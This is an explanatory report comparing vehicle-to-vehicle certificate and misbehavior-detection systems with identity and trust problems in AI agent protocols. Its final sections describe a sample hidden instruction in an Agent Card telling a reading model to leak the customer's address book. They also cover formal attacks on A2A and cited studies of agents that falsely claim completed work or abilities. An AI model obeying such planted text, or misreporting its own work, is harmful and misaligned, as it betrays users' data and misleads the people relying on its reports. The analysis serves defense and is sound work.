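One argument for early rules is that an agent's owner pays for logs and identity checks, while much of the benefit goes to strangers who deal with the agent. China's experience suggests that few companies will adopt voluntary standards in that situation. Carmakers there had a common specification and still left V2V out of about 96% of new passenger cars. Evidence can also be lost while rules are delayed. Rosenberg and Jennings describe a "sidebar", in which one agent consults another and the user sees none of the exchange. If neither agent keeps a record, the user may never learn which one supplied a false answer, and a law passed later cannot recover that information. Rules also cost less to follow when companies can build them into new products.

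The case for waiting is that regulators could easily require the wrong thing. MCP dropped its opening handshake in July 2026, less than two years after its launch. A rule written in early 2026 that required every server to log the handshake would have been obsolete within months, and companies might have kept the old design just to comply. Detailed rules would also favor large companies over small developers, because large companies can afford lawyers and seats on standards committees. And if a law named a protocol, anyone trying to replace it would have to get the law changed as well as offer a better product.

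Incident reports are the easiest requirement to defend now, because they need no common protocol. A government could require owners to report when an agent exceeds its permissions and causes injury, serious financial loss or a data breach. Regulators would then learn which failures are common before they prescribe a remedy. The threshold matters because serious cases would be hard to find among reports of every mistake. Owners would also need some assurance that an honest report would not automatically lead to punishment.

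A basic identity rule could also work early. When an agent makes a purchase or signs an agreement, the other party should be able to find out which person or company is legally responsible. The law could require this without specifying which credential to use. It should not require an agent to reveal its customer's name in every exchange, because vendors could then track people from one service to another.

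Logging needs more care. For consequential actions, a law could require an agent's owner to record what the agent was asked to do, who gave permission, what it did and when. The law could also set how long the owner keeps these records and who may see them, but leave the file format open. Broader logging that captured complete conversations would put private information at risk of theft. A record linking every agent in a job would also be useful, but engineers haven't yet agreed on a common identifier for this, so a government should support trials before requiring one.

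The case for compulsory interoperability is weaker. Companies can already connect agents through several protocols, and nobody yet knows which functions agents will need when their owners are strangers. A government could still act if a dominant company blocked competitors' agents without a good security reason. It could also require open interfaces for the agents it buys, which would give suppliers a reason to support a standard while leaving the rest of the market free to try others. Rules would be most likely to lock in an immature design if they covered message formats, the division of work between MCP and A2A, or how agents make binding promises.

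India's draft shows one way to keep a legal duty in place while the technology changes. It refers to AIS-230 as "amended from time to time", so engineers can update the standard without a new rule. An agent law could do the same, but then whoever amended the standard could change what the law requires. If the law referred to MCP, that power would belong to a small group of maintainers, some of them employed by companies the law was meant to regulate, so a public body would need to approve each new version before it became binding.

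National differences would also cause more problems for agents than for cars. Cars in India and Japan never share a road, so their incompatible radios raise manufacturing costs but don't block any warnings. But a planning agent in India may need a route from a vendor's agent in Japan. If each country required its own identity format, the two agents would need a translator or could not do business. Governments that want to prescribe a format should therefore agree on it with one another first.

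## Certificates: how a car or an agent authenticates a stranger

The second driver on the blind curve brakes because of a message from an unknown car. Anyone with a suitable radio could send such a message, so the receiving unit has to check within a fraction of a second that it came from genuine equipment. The unit can't check with a server, because it may have no network connection and has no time to wait for a reply. Giving every car a permanent number would make the check easy, but anyone with a few roadside receivers could then track people's movements. V2V therefore needs a credential that proves a sender is authorized without revealing which car it is.

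### Signatures and certificates

A digital signature relies on two linked numbers, a private key that the sender keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The sender's unit computes the signature, a short number, from the message and the private key. The receiver then runs a second calculation on the message, the signature and the public key, which succeeds only if the matching private key signed exactly that message. If someone changes the speed in the message from 80 to 30 on the way, the check fails. Signing does not encrypt the message, so any receiver can read it.

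V2V uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA). All users share a curve, a starting point *G* on it, and a rule for adding points on the curve. The private key is a very large whole number *a*, and the public key is the point *A* = *aG*, the sum of *a* copies of *G*. Computing *A* from *a* is quick, but an ordinary computer using published methods can't recover *a* from *A* in any useful time.

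Anyone can create a pair of keys, so a valid signature alone does not show that the sender is a real car. The sender also needs a certificate, a short statement that the holder of a certain public key may send Basic Safety Messages until a certain date. An organization called a certificate authority signs the certificate. The receiving car checks the authority's signature on the certificate and then the sender's signature on the message. The car accepts the authority's signature because a chain of certificates links the authority to a root authority, whose public key is already stored in the car.

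The security data take up more space than the driving data they protect. *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication* (Abrar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) divides a complete 301-byte transmission into 39 bytes of driving data, a 28-byte security header, a 64-byte signature and a 170-byte certificate. To save space, a car attaches the full certificate to every fifth message and an 8-byte abbreviation to the other four, which shrink to 139 bytes. The signature makes up 21% of a long message and 46% of a short one, and the driving data make up less than a quarter of everything the car sends.

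The abbreviation can delay verification. A receiver that first hears a car just after it has sent a full certificate has to wait almost half a second for the next one before it can check any of the car's messages. At 80 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 11 metres in that time.

### How an American car gets its certificates

A consortium of carmakers developed the American design, the Security Credential Management System, with the Department of Transportation. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) explains how it works. The system is meant to protect drivers from both outsiders with radio receivers and insiders at the organizations that issue the certificates.

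To keep outsiders from tracking it, the car uses pseudonym certificates, which contain no name, license plate or serial number, and changes them often, such as every five minutes. In the Ann Arbor trial, each certificate was valid for a single five-minute period. A car needed 105,120 of them a year, and more than 95% would have gone unused because most people drive for less than an hour a day. Brecht and colleagues instead proposed weekly batches of at least 20 certificates, all valid for the whole week, which comes to at least 1,040 a year. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) describes cars that carry three years' worth, so they can go a long time without a connection.

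The drawback is that someone who takes over one unit can pose as 20 cars at once, which engineers call a Sybil attack.

Against insiders, the design divides the work among organizations so that none of them can link a car to its certificates. A car gets its certificates as follows:

1. In a secure setting such as a factory, the car receives the root certificates and an enrollment certificate, which works like a passport. The car shows this passport only to the credential system and never broadcasts it.
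2. The car creates a private key *a* and sends the public key *A* to the registration authority, along with a formula *f* for generating more keys. A proxy hides the car's network address.
3. The registration authority checks the enrollment certificate and expands *A* into thousands of public keys. The key for certificate *i* is *A* + *f*(*i*)*G*. It splits them into single requests, shuffles these with requests from other cars, and passes them on. The test version shuffled 10,000 requests or a day's worth, whichever came first.
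4. The pseudonym certificate authority adds a random amount *c* to each key, signs the certificate, and encrypts it so that only the car can read it.
5. The registration authority bundles the encrypted certificates by week, and the car downloads them when it has a connection.

Engineers call steps 2 to 4 butterfly key expansion. It works because adding private keys has the same effect as adding the corresponding points on the curve. Suppose the car's private key is 5 (real keys have more than 70 digits), the formula gives 3 for the first certificate, and the certificate authority adds 4. The public key in the certificate is 5*G* + 3*G* + 4*G* = 12*G*. The car has all three numbers, so it can work out the private key, 12. The registration authority knows the formula but not the 5 or the 4, and the certificate authority knows only the 4. With this method, the car makes one small request instead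 of thousands, and the system can keep issuing certificates for years without another.

| Organization | What it knows | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | The car's network address | The encrypted request |
| Registration authority | Which enrolled car made the request | The contents of the certificates |
| Pseudonym certificate authority | The contents of each certificate | Which car gets it, or which certificates belong together |
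| Each of two linkage authorities | Half of the information needed to link a car's certificates | The other half |

The separation works only if the organizations are independent. If one company bought both the registration authority and the pseudonym certificate authority, it could match cars to certificates. A court with power over all the organizations could also order them to combine their records.

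### How one entry revokes thousands of certificates

Some cars will send false data because of a fault or an attack, and other cars need to know which certificates to ignore. Listing every certificate in just one revoked car could take 3,120 entries. The two linkage authorities exist to shorten that list.

Each linkage authority picks a secret random number, the seed, for each car. Every week it calculates a new seed from the previous one with a hash function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. It then derives one number for each certificate in the batch from that week's seed. The pseudonym certificate authority combines the numbers from the two linkage authorities into a 9-byte linkage value and puts it in the certificate. To anyone else, a car's linkage values look unrelated.

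To revoke a car, a misbehavior authority obtains the current week's seed from each of the two linkage authorities, with help from the other organizations, and publishes both seeds. Every other car can then calculate the revoked car's linkage values from that week on and ignore any message with a matching certificate. The car's earlier certificates stay unlinkable because nobody can run the hash backward. But if the revoked car keeps transmitting, anyone with the published seeds can track it, even if its only offense was a broken sensor. The registration authority also refuses the car new certificates, and the car must enroll again to rejoin.

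The list could still outgrow a car's storage. Brecht and colleagues assumed that every car would have room for at least 10,000 entries, or about 400 kilobytes, which is enough to list one car in 30,000 in a fleet of 300 million. If 1% of the fleet were on the list, it would take up about 120 megabytes. Cars with less storage would have to keep only the most relevant entries, such as those for nearby vehicles. Cars could pass the list to one another, and one simulation found that a single roadside unit could supply all of Zurich this way within a few hours.

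### How Europe does it

Europe's pseudonym certificates are called authorization tickets. A car requests them from an authorization authority. According to *Comparison of Credential Management Systems* (2026), that authority forwards the car's signed proof of enrollment to a separate enrollment authority, which checks it and replies. This exchange covers part of the work done in the American system by a registration authority, which Europe doesn't have.

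The European system mostly relies on passive revocation for cars instead of revocation lists. The authorities stop issuing tickets to a misbehaving car and wait for its existing ones to expire. This is simpler and reveals nothing that would help anyone track the car, but the car can keep sending trusted messages until its last ticket expires. Passive revocation therefore works best when cars connect often and carry few tickets.

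### Who runs the system and whom it trusts

At full scale, the American system would issue about 300 billion certificates a year. Brecht and colleagues believed that the largest comparable system at the time, for payment cards, issued fewer than 10 billion. NHTSA included the security system in its 2017 cost estimate, so buyers would have paid for it in the price of a new car. But the system has to work for as long as the car does, so a carmaker that pays for certificates keeps paying for years after the sale.

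Private companies issue the certificates, and more than one company can run a root authority. A car that trusts only one root will ignore cars whose certificates come from another. 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025) reports that the United States and Canada had no common policy for deciding which providers to trust. Two cars could have the same radio and message format and still reject each other's warnings. A few providers had written their own policies, and the American coordinating company, SCMS Manager, had published a partial draft. 5GAA found that commercial incentives alone had not been enough to produce a common policy.

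The technical solution is a list of trusted roots that no single organization controls. Several independent organizations, called electors, vote to add or remove a root by signing a statement. Cars accept the change if enough electors have signed, and 5GAA's draft policy requires three out of five. If a root is compromised, the electors can replace it without recalling every car, though cars with certificates from the old root need new ones before other cars will trust them again.

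Europe has one list of trusted certificate authorities for all members. According to ISO/TC 204's *EU CCMS Security Policy*, the trust list manager decides which authorities may take part. The European Commission publishes the list on a website that it still describes as a pilot.

### How someone could still track a car

Many citizens who commented on NHTSA's proposal and many drivers in Ann Arbor worried about privacy. The certificates reduce the risk of tracking but don't remove it.

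The simplest way to track a car across a certificate change is to keep listening. If one certificate disappears and another appears a tenth of a second later and two metres further on, at the same speed and in the same lane, they almost certainly belong to the same car. Brecht and colleagues acknowledge that someone who records every message can reconstruct a car's path. They aimed to stop an eavesdropper with receivers in two distant places from learning that the same car had passed both.

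Even that protection is incomplete, because cars reuse certificates. A car that is driven an hour a day and changes certificates every five minutes makes 84 changes a week, so with 20 certificates it uses each about four times. A receiver near the driver's home and another near a clinic might therefore record the same certificate on different days of that week. A batch of 100, the maximum in 5GAA's draft, would avoid reuse here, but a hijacked unit could then pose as 100 cars. More certificates also need more storage and a larger distribution system, as *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) points out.

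Small manufacturing differences can identify a radio whatever certificate it uses. Brecht and colleagues did not design against this or against large networks of receivers, and suggested that laws might be needed as well as technology. Cameras can already track cars by their license plates, but a radio receiver works without a line of sight, and V2V messages give precise positions and speeds in digital form.

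### Replacing the signature in a car that lasts 15 years

An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could calculate any car's private key from its ECDSA public key and then sign messages as that car. *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* (Yoshizawa, Abidin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to disallow ECDSA after 2035. Abrar and colleagues expect today's cars to last nearly 15 years and roadside units up to 20, so a car sold in 2026 could still be on the road in 2041.

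NIST has selected three quantum-resistant signature methods, but their signatures are much larger. Abrar and colleagues compared their sizes with the largest message that the American C-V2X profile can send in one piece, which is 2,481 bytes.

| Method | Signature (bytes) | Message with full certificate | Message with abbreviation | Fits in one piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | 64 | 301 | 139 | Yes |
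| Falcon-512 | 666 | 1,735 | 741 | Yes |
| Dilithium-2 | 2,420 | 3,904 | 2,495 | No |
| SPHINCS+ | 7,856 | 8,060 | 7,931 | No |

Dilithium-2 exceeds the limit by 14 bytes even without the certificate. Falcon-512 fits, but each message normally takes up 40% of the channel's width, so cars' messages start to collide in lighter traffic. Abrar and colleagues simulated an intersection with a roadside receiver and measured the share of messages that arrived. The usual safety threshold is 90%. With a clear view and 10 vehicles per kilometre, ECDSA delivered 95% and Falcon-512 delivered 93%. At 20 vehicles per kilometre, ECDSA stayed at 95%, but Falcon-512 fell to 80%. Neither reached the threshold when buildings blocked the signal. The simulator left out a required feature that reduces repeated collisions, so real equipment might do better.

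During a changeover, cars could send both an old and a new signature. Yoshizawa and colleagues cite earlier work in which this halved the channel's capacity once about 30% of vehicles did so, even with Falcon-512. They propose replacing the signature and public key with a short mathematical proof that the car has a valid signature. In their tests, this made messages more than 95% smaller with most of the new methods. But their proof system, Bulletproofs, relies on the same mathematical problem as ECDSA, so someone with a quantum computer could forge the proof. The idea needs a different proof system before it can replace ECDSA.

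Abrar and colleagues suggest that cars could use Falcon-512 on quiet roads and ECDSA in heavy traffic. That would keep the channel clear, but a forger would use ECDSA. Any gradual changeover has the same problem. The new signature gives cars little protection as long as they still accept the old one, but once they reject the old one, they also ignore messages from older cars that can't be updated. The regulator or industry group that sets the cutoff date has to weigh one harm against the other.

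Protecting privacy from quantum computers requires a separate fix. Butterfly key expansion relies on the same mathematics as ECDSA, so a registration authority with a quantum computer could decrypt the certificates it had passed on, including copies stored years earlier, and see which belonged to the same car. *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System* (2026) replaces this step with quantum-resistant encryption. Signatures, by contrast, need replacing only before a suitable quantum computer exists, because a forged safety message is useful only when it is sent.

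Under Brecht and colleagues' plan for changing algorithms, each car would receive a software update and then request a new enrollment certificate. This assumes the car's security chip can run the new algorithm. 5GAA's draft recommends equipment that can switch algorithms, but all the signature algorithms it lists are forms of ECDSA.

AI agents avoid most of this difficulty because their software is easy to update and a few extra kilobytes make little difference to an internet connection.

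### Who vouches for an agent

An agent can also check credentials more easily than a car can, because it is usually online and can ask a server whether a credential is still valid. Deciding what the credential should prove is harder. A car receiving a V2V warning only needs to know that the sender is an authorized device, but a vendor's route agent may need to know which company runs the planning agent, whether a customer gave it permission, and who will pay if something goes wrong.

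The vendor can sign its Agent Card, the file that describes its A2A agent. A valid signature shows that someone holding the vendor's key signed the card and that nobody has altered it since. The vendor is vouching for itself, so the signature is not evidence that its routes are good. If a thief copies the key, the vendor can publish a new one and withdraw the old one, but a client that has saved the old key may keep accepting forged cards until it checks the vendor's keys again.

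Agents usually get permission through OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes how A2A uses it. Suppose a customer wants the planning agent to use the addresses saved in their account with the route vendor. The agent sends the customer to the vendor's login page, where the customer approves access to the addresses but not to payment details. The vendor's server then issues a token, a piece of data that the agent includes with each request.

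The token shows what the customer allowed, but not whether the agent is doing what the customer wanted. A thief who copies an ordinary token can use it too. The customer can withdraw permission on the vendor's server, but some services check only the token's signature and expiry time, so they may accept the token until it expires. Tokens that last only a few minutes limit the damage.

The Agent Network Protocol uses decentralized identifiers. An agent's owner creates an identifier and publishes a document listing the agent's public keys, which other agents use to check its signatures. No central authority has to approve the identifier, so strangers can start communicating easily. But the identifier proves only that the same key holder is present each time. To show that the holder is a licensed travel agency, for example, the agent needs a separate credential from an organization that the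 other side trusts.

MCP does not require software to check that a tool comes from the expected provider, so an agent connected to two servers that both offer a tool named "search" might call the wrong one. Anbiaee and colleagues connected several servers at once and measured how often the wrong provider's tool ran under different rules for choosing between them.

Even when all these checks work, they may not identify anyone who is legally responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes an independent registry that ties each agent to an identified person or company, along with machine-readable legal terms and a way to end the agent's authority. It leaves open how the registry would be governed and how it would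 withstand attacks, and nobody has yet shown that it works in practice.

| Credential | Who vouches | For what | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2V pseudonym certificate | Certificate authority | An authorized device sent this | Publish two seeds, or stop issuing certificates |
| Signed Agent Card | The agent's publisher | This is the publisher's own description | Withdraw the key and replace the card |
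| OAuth token | The server that issued it | A user or company allowed this access | Cancel it on the server, or let it expire |
| Decentralized identifier | Its holder | The same key holder is present | Change or deactivate the published document |
| Registered agent ID (proposed) | The registry | A named person or company is responsible | End the agent's authority in the registry |

### Why agents need a link to an owner

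A driver who receives a warning does not need to know who sent it, because the two drivers have no transaction to settle and will probably never meet again. But when an agent orders goods or promises a delivery, the other party may need to collect a payment or bring a claim months later, and for that it needs the name of a person or company it can take to court.

Revocation also depends on that link. A revoked car can't easily return because its owner would need another enrolled unit, but an agent's owner can replace it in seconds with one that has a new key. Banning only the key therefore achieves almost nothing. A marketplace has to be able to recognize the owner, or require something costly to replace, such as a deposit.

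But an owner can be accountable without being visible to everyone. A person might use an agent to ask about treatment for an illness or compare divorce lawyers' prices. A company might not want suppliers to know it is looking at a new market. If every request carried the same owner ID, vendors could combine their records on that owner. For questions that create no debt and carry little risk, an agent may not need to identify its owner.

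The V2V design suggests a compromise for purchases. A bank or another trusted company could check the owner once and give the agent a different pseudonym for each vendor. The vendor would learn that the agent has an accountable owner and may spend up to $500, but would not learn the owner's name. If a dispute arose, the vendor could ask a court or an agreed arbitrator to obtain the name. As in V2V, two organizations could each hold half the information, so that neither alone could follow the owner's dealings.

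Agents would not need butterfly keys or three years of stored certificates for this, because they can request a new credential at any time. But if every vendor checks each credential with the issuer, the issuer learns where the agent does business. Credentials that expire within minutes make most of those checks unnecessary, provided the issuer doesn't need to know which vendor each one is for.

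## When an authenticated message is false

A valid signature shows that a message came from an authorized device, but not that the message is true. If a car's satellite receiver reports the wrong lane, the V2V unit signs the wrong position just as it would sign the right one. Engineers call the search for such messages misbehavior detection, and it has to deal with accidental faults as well as attacks. Van der Heijden and Kargl's paper on vehicle networks, *Open issues in differentiating misbehavior and anomalies for VANETs*, lists damaged sensors, delayed messages and software bugs among the causes of incorrect messages.

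### A parked car that reports itself in the road

A car is parked in a driveway just past a blind curve. Its V2V unit is genuine and has current certificates, but the car's owner has tampered with the position data the unit receives. The unit broadcasts ten times a second that the car is stopped in the traffic lane.

Another driver, travelling at 80 kilometres an hour, is 60 metres from the reported position and will reach it in less than three seconds. The receiving unit verifies the signature and certificate and warns the driver, who brakes hard for a car that isn't there. Someone following too closely may then cause a crash.

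The braking car also truthfully broadcasts its own braking, so equipped cars behind it warn their drivers too. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar chain in a simulation where some cars reacted to messages automatically. A stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, and a car following its messages began to move. About a second later, that car's accurate report of its own movement caused another car to start moving.

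### The layers of misbehavior detection

The simplest layer checks whether a single message is plausible. A receiver can reject a position beyond radio range or a speed no car could achieve. The parked car passes this check because a car could be standing 60 metres away. A receiver could also distrust any unknown sender that first appears close by, but a car also appears this way when it has just started its engine or changed its pseudonym certificate.

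The next layer compares messages over time. If a car reports 50 kilometres an hour but its reported position barely changes, one of the two values is wrong. The parked car passes this check too, because it reports a speed of zero and a position that never changes.

The receiver can also compare the message with what its own radar and camera detect. This is a strong check, because the sender doesn't control those sensors, but here the trees block their view. By the time the camera detects an empty lane, the driver has already braked. A carmaker could require the sensors to confirm a danger before the car warns its driver, but V2V would then give no warning when the sensors' view is blocked, which is when it adds most to radar.

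Neighboring cars can help expose a false message by sharing what their sensors detect. An oncoming car that has just driven through the reported position could broadcast that the lane is empty. Gaber and colleagues describe an earlier system, MISO-V, that used neighbors' observations to reject a nonexistent vehicle at a T-junction. This approach needs other equipped cars nearby, and it makes a new attack possible. Someone who controls a unit with 20 valid certificates can invent 19 witnesses to support a false report, or use them to discredit an honest car, which researchers call bad-mouthing.

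Finally, cars can report suspicious messages to a central authority, which compares reports from many places and can have the sender's certificates revoked. The authority has more evidence and more time than any driver, so its decision can be more reliable, but it protects only drivers who encounter the sender later.

### When almost every sender is honest

Suppose one car in 10,000 sends false data, and a detector catches 99% of these cars (its recall) but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Among a million cars, the detector catches 99 of the 100 false senders and also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest cars. Fewer than 1% of its 10,098 alarms are correct.

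That last share is the detector's precision. If *b* is the share of senders that are false, *r* the recall and *f* the share of honest senders wrongly flagged, then

precision = *r*·*b* / (*r*·*b* + *f*·(1 − *b*))

The same detector therefore performs very differently depending on who is sending.

| Share of false senders | Correct alarms |
|---|---|
| 30% | 97.7% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9.0% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% |

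Test data usually resemble the top row. In *VeReMi_Extension*, a labelled collection of simulated messages, only about 59% are honest. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because if one car in 10,000 sends false messages, a program that never raises an alarm is right about 99.99% of cars.

Judging every message separately makes the problem worse. A car with 100 equipped neighbors receives about 1,000 messages a second, so even an error rate of one in a million would cause a false alarm about every 17 minutes.

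Combining checks helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the authority acts only when two detectors agree, each with the error rates above. If their errors are independent, together they wrongly flag only 0.01% of honest cars, and about half of their joint alarms are correct. But a satellite error between tall buildings could mislead both, in which case the second detector adds little.

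The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. Treating one doubtful message with caution does little harm, although the receiver may miss a real danger. But revocation silences a car until it enrolls again, and a 1% error rate would wrongly flag far more cars than a revocation list is guaranteed to hold.

### What the experiments found

Researchers long tested their detectors on private simulations, so nobody could compare the results. *VeReMi* (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018) provided a common dataset of 225 simulations, each covering 100 seconds of traffic on a model of Luxembourg's roads. In each simulation, an average of 10%, 20% or 30% of the cars sent false positions, using one of five methods. In some simulations, for example, these cars reported a fixed point, and in others they shifted their true position by a constant distance.

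The researchers ran four simple checks on the data, and none worked against every attack. A limit on plausible distance caught most fixed and random positions. The constant shift was much harder to catch, because a car that always reports itself 290 metres from its true position still appears to move normally. When 30% of the cars in dense traffic used that attack, 30% of the alarms from a check on distance moved were correct, no better than flagging messages at random. A check on speed also raised false alarms when honest cars braked for traffic lights.

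Newer detectors learn patterns from data. Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, trained one that uses a sequence of messages and its own earlier decisions. They measured it with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. With complete data from an extended version of VeReMi, it scored 0.97 to 1.0 on four types of false position or speed, and 0.82 on delayed messages. When 20% of the values were missing at random, its score for fixed false positions dropped from 0.98 to 0.58.

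Sedar and Kalalas then simulated an attacker who filled such gaps with numbers chosen to look normal. The attacker fooled the detector in 58% to 78% of attempts, although the detector's overall accuracy stayed around 90%. An older method based on decision trees had done worse on most types of incomplete data, but the same attacker fooled it in at most 35% of attempts. A detector that handles ordinary faults better can therefore be worse against a deliberate attacker.

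False messages can also mislead roadside equipment. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) examines a government-sponsored system that uses cars' messages to control traffic lights. The system had cut total delay by 26.6% in earlier road tests. The researchers assumed that every certificate worked and that a single car sent false positions and speeds.

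The system was most vulnerable when only some cars had V2V, because it then had to estimate where the others were. One false report could make it give green time to a queue of cars that did not exist. Chen and colleagues filmed a real intersection for an hour, counted the vehicles and reproduced the traffic in a simulator. When half of the cars had V2V, the attack almost tripled total delay. In one run with three-quarters of the cars equipped, 22% of the vehicles that arrived during the jam took more than seven minutes to make a half-minute trip.

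Chen and colleagues concluded that checks on the messages alone would probably fail, because the attacker controlled all the information the system had about the car. They recommended comparing the messages with data from cameras or from detectors already buried under the road. Shen, Wan and colleagues later developed that approach in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*.

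The traffic-light result is the most likely to carry over to roads, because the test used the system's released software and real traffic counts. But the attack ran only in a simulator, and an operator might notice the jam and switch the lights to a fixed schedule.

The crash figures from Gaber and colleagues are much less transferable. False speed reports raised the number of collisions from 66 to 105, but four of the nine groups of attacks had fewer collisions than the run without attackers. That run had 66 collisions among 1,870 vehicles in an hour, far more than a real town would have. In the attack runs, one in five cars was an attacker, message security was off, and cars ignored the simulator's normal safe-speed check while following commands from the messages.

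None of these studies measured how often real cars send false messages, so we can't infer the detectors' precision on the road from them. Real roads also cause errors that a simulation may leave out. In the Ann Arbor trial, ramps and overpasses caused many false intersection alerts without any attack.

### Four ways an agent can mislead

An AI agent with valid credentials can also send false messages. Unlike a broken promise, a false statement is already false when the agent sends it. Security studies from 2026 describe four problems that need different defenses.

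Impersonation is the attack closest to what certificates prevent. MCP links tools only loosely to their providers, so an attacker can give a server a name much like a trusted server's. Identity can also get lost when agents pass work along. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) points out that A2A authenticates each connection separately. If a planning agent hires a vendor that hires a map company, the map company can verify the vendor but not the original client. A dishonest vendor could also collect the credentials that pass through it.

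An agent can make false claims about its abilities even when everyone's identity is certain. The publisher of an Agent Card describes the agent's skills, and A2A has no way to verify that description. Lotfi and colleagues built a formal model of the A2A specification and found 11 attacks open to an agent that follows every rule, even with all optional safeguards switched on. In one, an agent advertises a skill it lacks, receives confidential data with the task and returns an invented result without causing a protocol error.

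A route vendor's card might include a hidden instruction for any model reading it to ignore other vendors and attach the customer's address book. Conventional software would store the instruction as text, but a language model might follow it. The fixed fields at the core of a Basic Safety Message have no room for such an instruction.

Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, searched 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 public Agent Cards. They altered real cards to test a checker that looks for falsely claimed abilities, hidden instructions and similar tricks. With the best language model, it caught 97.0% of the manipulated cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones. On a separate set of invented cards, it caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of the manipulated ones, depending on the model.

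If one card in 1,000 were malicious, only about 5% of the best checker's alarms would be correct. False alarms matter less here than in cars, because a client can choose another vendor or ask a person to review the card. With 310 harmless cards, that person would have about five false alarms to review. A checker can't protect a client from a card containing a false but ordinary claim, such as "covers all of Japan".

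False reports of completed work are the best documented of the four problems, and they usually involve no attacker. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user complaints, found that 10.3% concerned agents that misreported their actions, while 3.1% concerned agents that made false statements about their tools or abilities. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one session outside that sample, an agent said it had fixed a database, but its code discarded every command meant to create the missing tables.

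In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files. The tasks were feasible. A file counted as opened if the agent had received even one distinctive line of it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have finished, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

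These rates come from agents working for their own users, so they may not hold between companies. If they did, the base-rate problem would almost disappear. With 37% of reports false, 98% of the alarms from the detector in the earlier calculation would be correct. But the evidence would be hard to get. Yang and colleagues built a detector that averaged an F1 score of 93% across faithful and unfaithful reports, but it needs a record of the agent's commands and their results. Smyth and colleagues also relied on such records, which an A2A client doesn't receive.

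### Which claims leave an independent record

Radar is a good check on a car's reported position because the sender can't alter the reading. To check an agent's claims, a client similarly needs a record that the agent and its owner don't control. The vendor's log is useful for finding honest mistakes, but a dishonest vendor could edit it.

| Claim by the vendor's agent | Independent record | What stays unchecked |
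|---|---|---|
| "I belong to this vendor" | The key on the vendor's domain | Whether a thief controls the key or domain |
| "I can plan routes in Japan" | Test requests with known answers | How it handles other requests |
| "I paid the toll" | The toll operator's account | Very little |
| "I checked live traffic" | A signed receipt from the traffic service | Whether the agent used the data |
| "This is the fastest route" | A second route service | Whether both services share an error |
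| "I deleted your address" | None | Whether a copy remains |

Claims about payments, bookings and deliveries are the easiest to check, because another organization records the event anyway. Claims about the agent's internal work are harder to check. A traffic service could sign a receipt for each request, and the vendor could pass it on to the client, but the receipts would reveal the vendor's suppliers and show only that the requests took place. No receipt could show that data no longer exist.

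Checking an answer can also take as much work as producing it, so a client may check only a sample. Suppose an agent lies in one job out of ten and the client checks 5% of its jobs at random. The client has about a 39% chance of catching at least one lie in 100 jobs, and about a 92% chance in 500. Spot checks therefore protect a client much better when it uses the same agent repeatedly than when it uses an agent only once.

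Hidden instructions need a different defense, because they make no claim that can be checked against a record. The client can screen the text, but it should also deny its agent any permission the job doesn't require, so that an agent with no need for the address book, for example, can't send it to anyone.

### Reputation, audits, attestation and liability

When a client can't check a claim directly, it may rely on the vendor's reputation. Ratings from many clients can reveal a pattern that none of them would notice alone, and a vendor with repeat business has a reason to protect its score. But clients can rate only the failures they discover. A route that looks reasonable may get five stars even if the agent never checked the traffic, so reputation is least reliable for the claims clients can't check, which is where they most need it. An attacker can also invent clients to submit ratings,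 just as it can invent witnesses to support false reports about cars.

An audit can go deeper, because an independent expert can inspect the vendor's records and run tests that a client couldn't afford. The main objection is that an agent can change the day after the audit. Anbiaee and colleagues warn of "rug pulls", in which a tool or agent behaves well until others depend on it and then turns harmful. Even an honest vendor may replace the underlying model or edit its instructions, and the old audit then describes a different agent. Random repeat audits would help, but a small vendor might not be able to afford them.

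Third-party attestation is a signed statement by an outsider about a specific fact. A testing laboratory might sign that version 4.2 of an agent passed certain tests, and secure hardware might sign that version 4.2 is the software now running. Together, these statements would show a client that the vendor hadn't swapped the agent after the tests, but not that a particular answer is true. Approved software can still make mistakes or receive bad data, just as the certified unit in the driveway receives a false position. The client also has to trust the laboratory, which the vendor probably pays.

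Liability puts the cost of a false statement on the agent's owner, who is usually in the best position to test the agent and limit what it may do. Clients don't need to understand how the agent works, and liability covers mistakes as well as fraud if the law is strict enough. But an injured client has to discover the falsehood, prove it and show that it caused a loss. If the only evidence is in the vendor's private log, a lawsuit may fail even when the client is right. A court could order the vendor to produce the log, but few clients would sue over a bad route. Liability is therefore most useful for large losses and for statements that leave a record outside the vendor's control.

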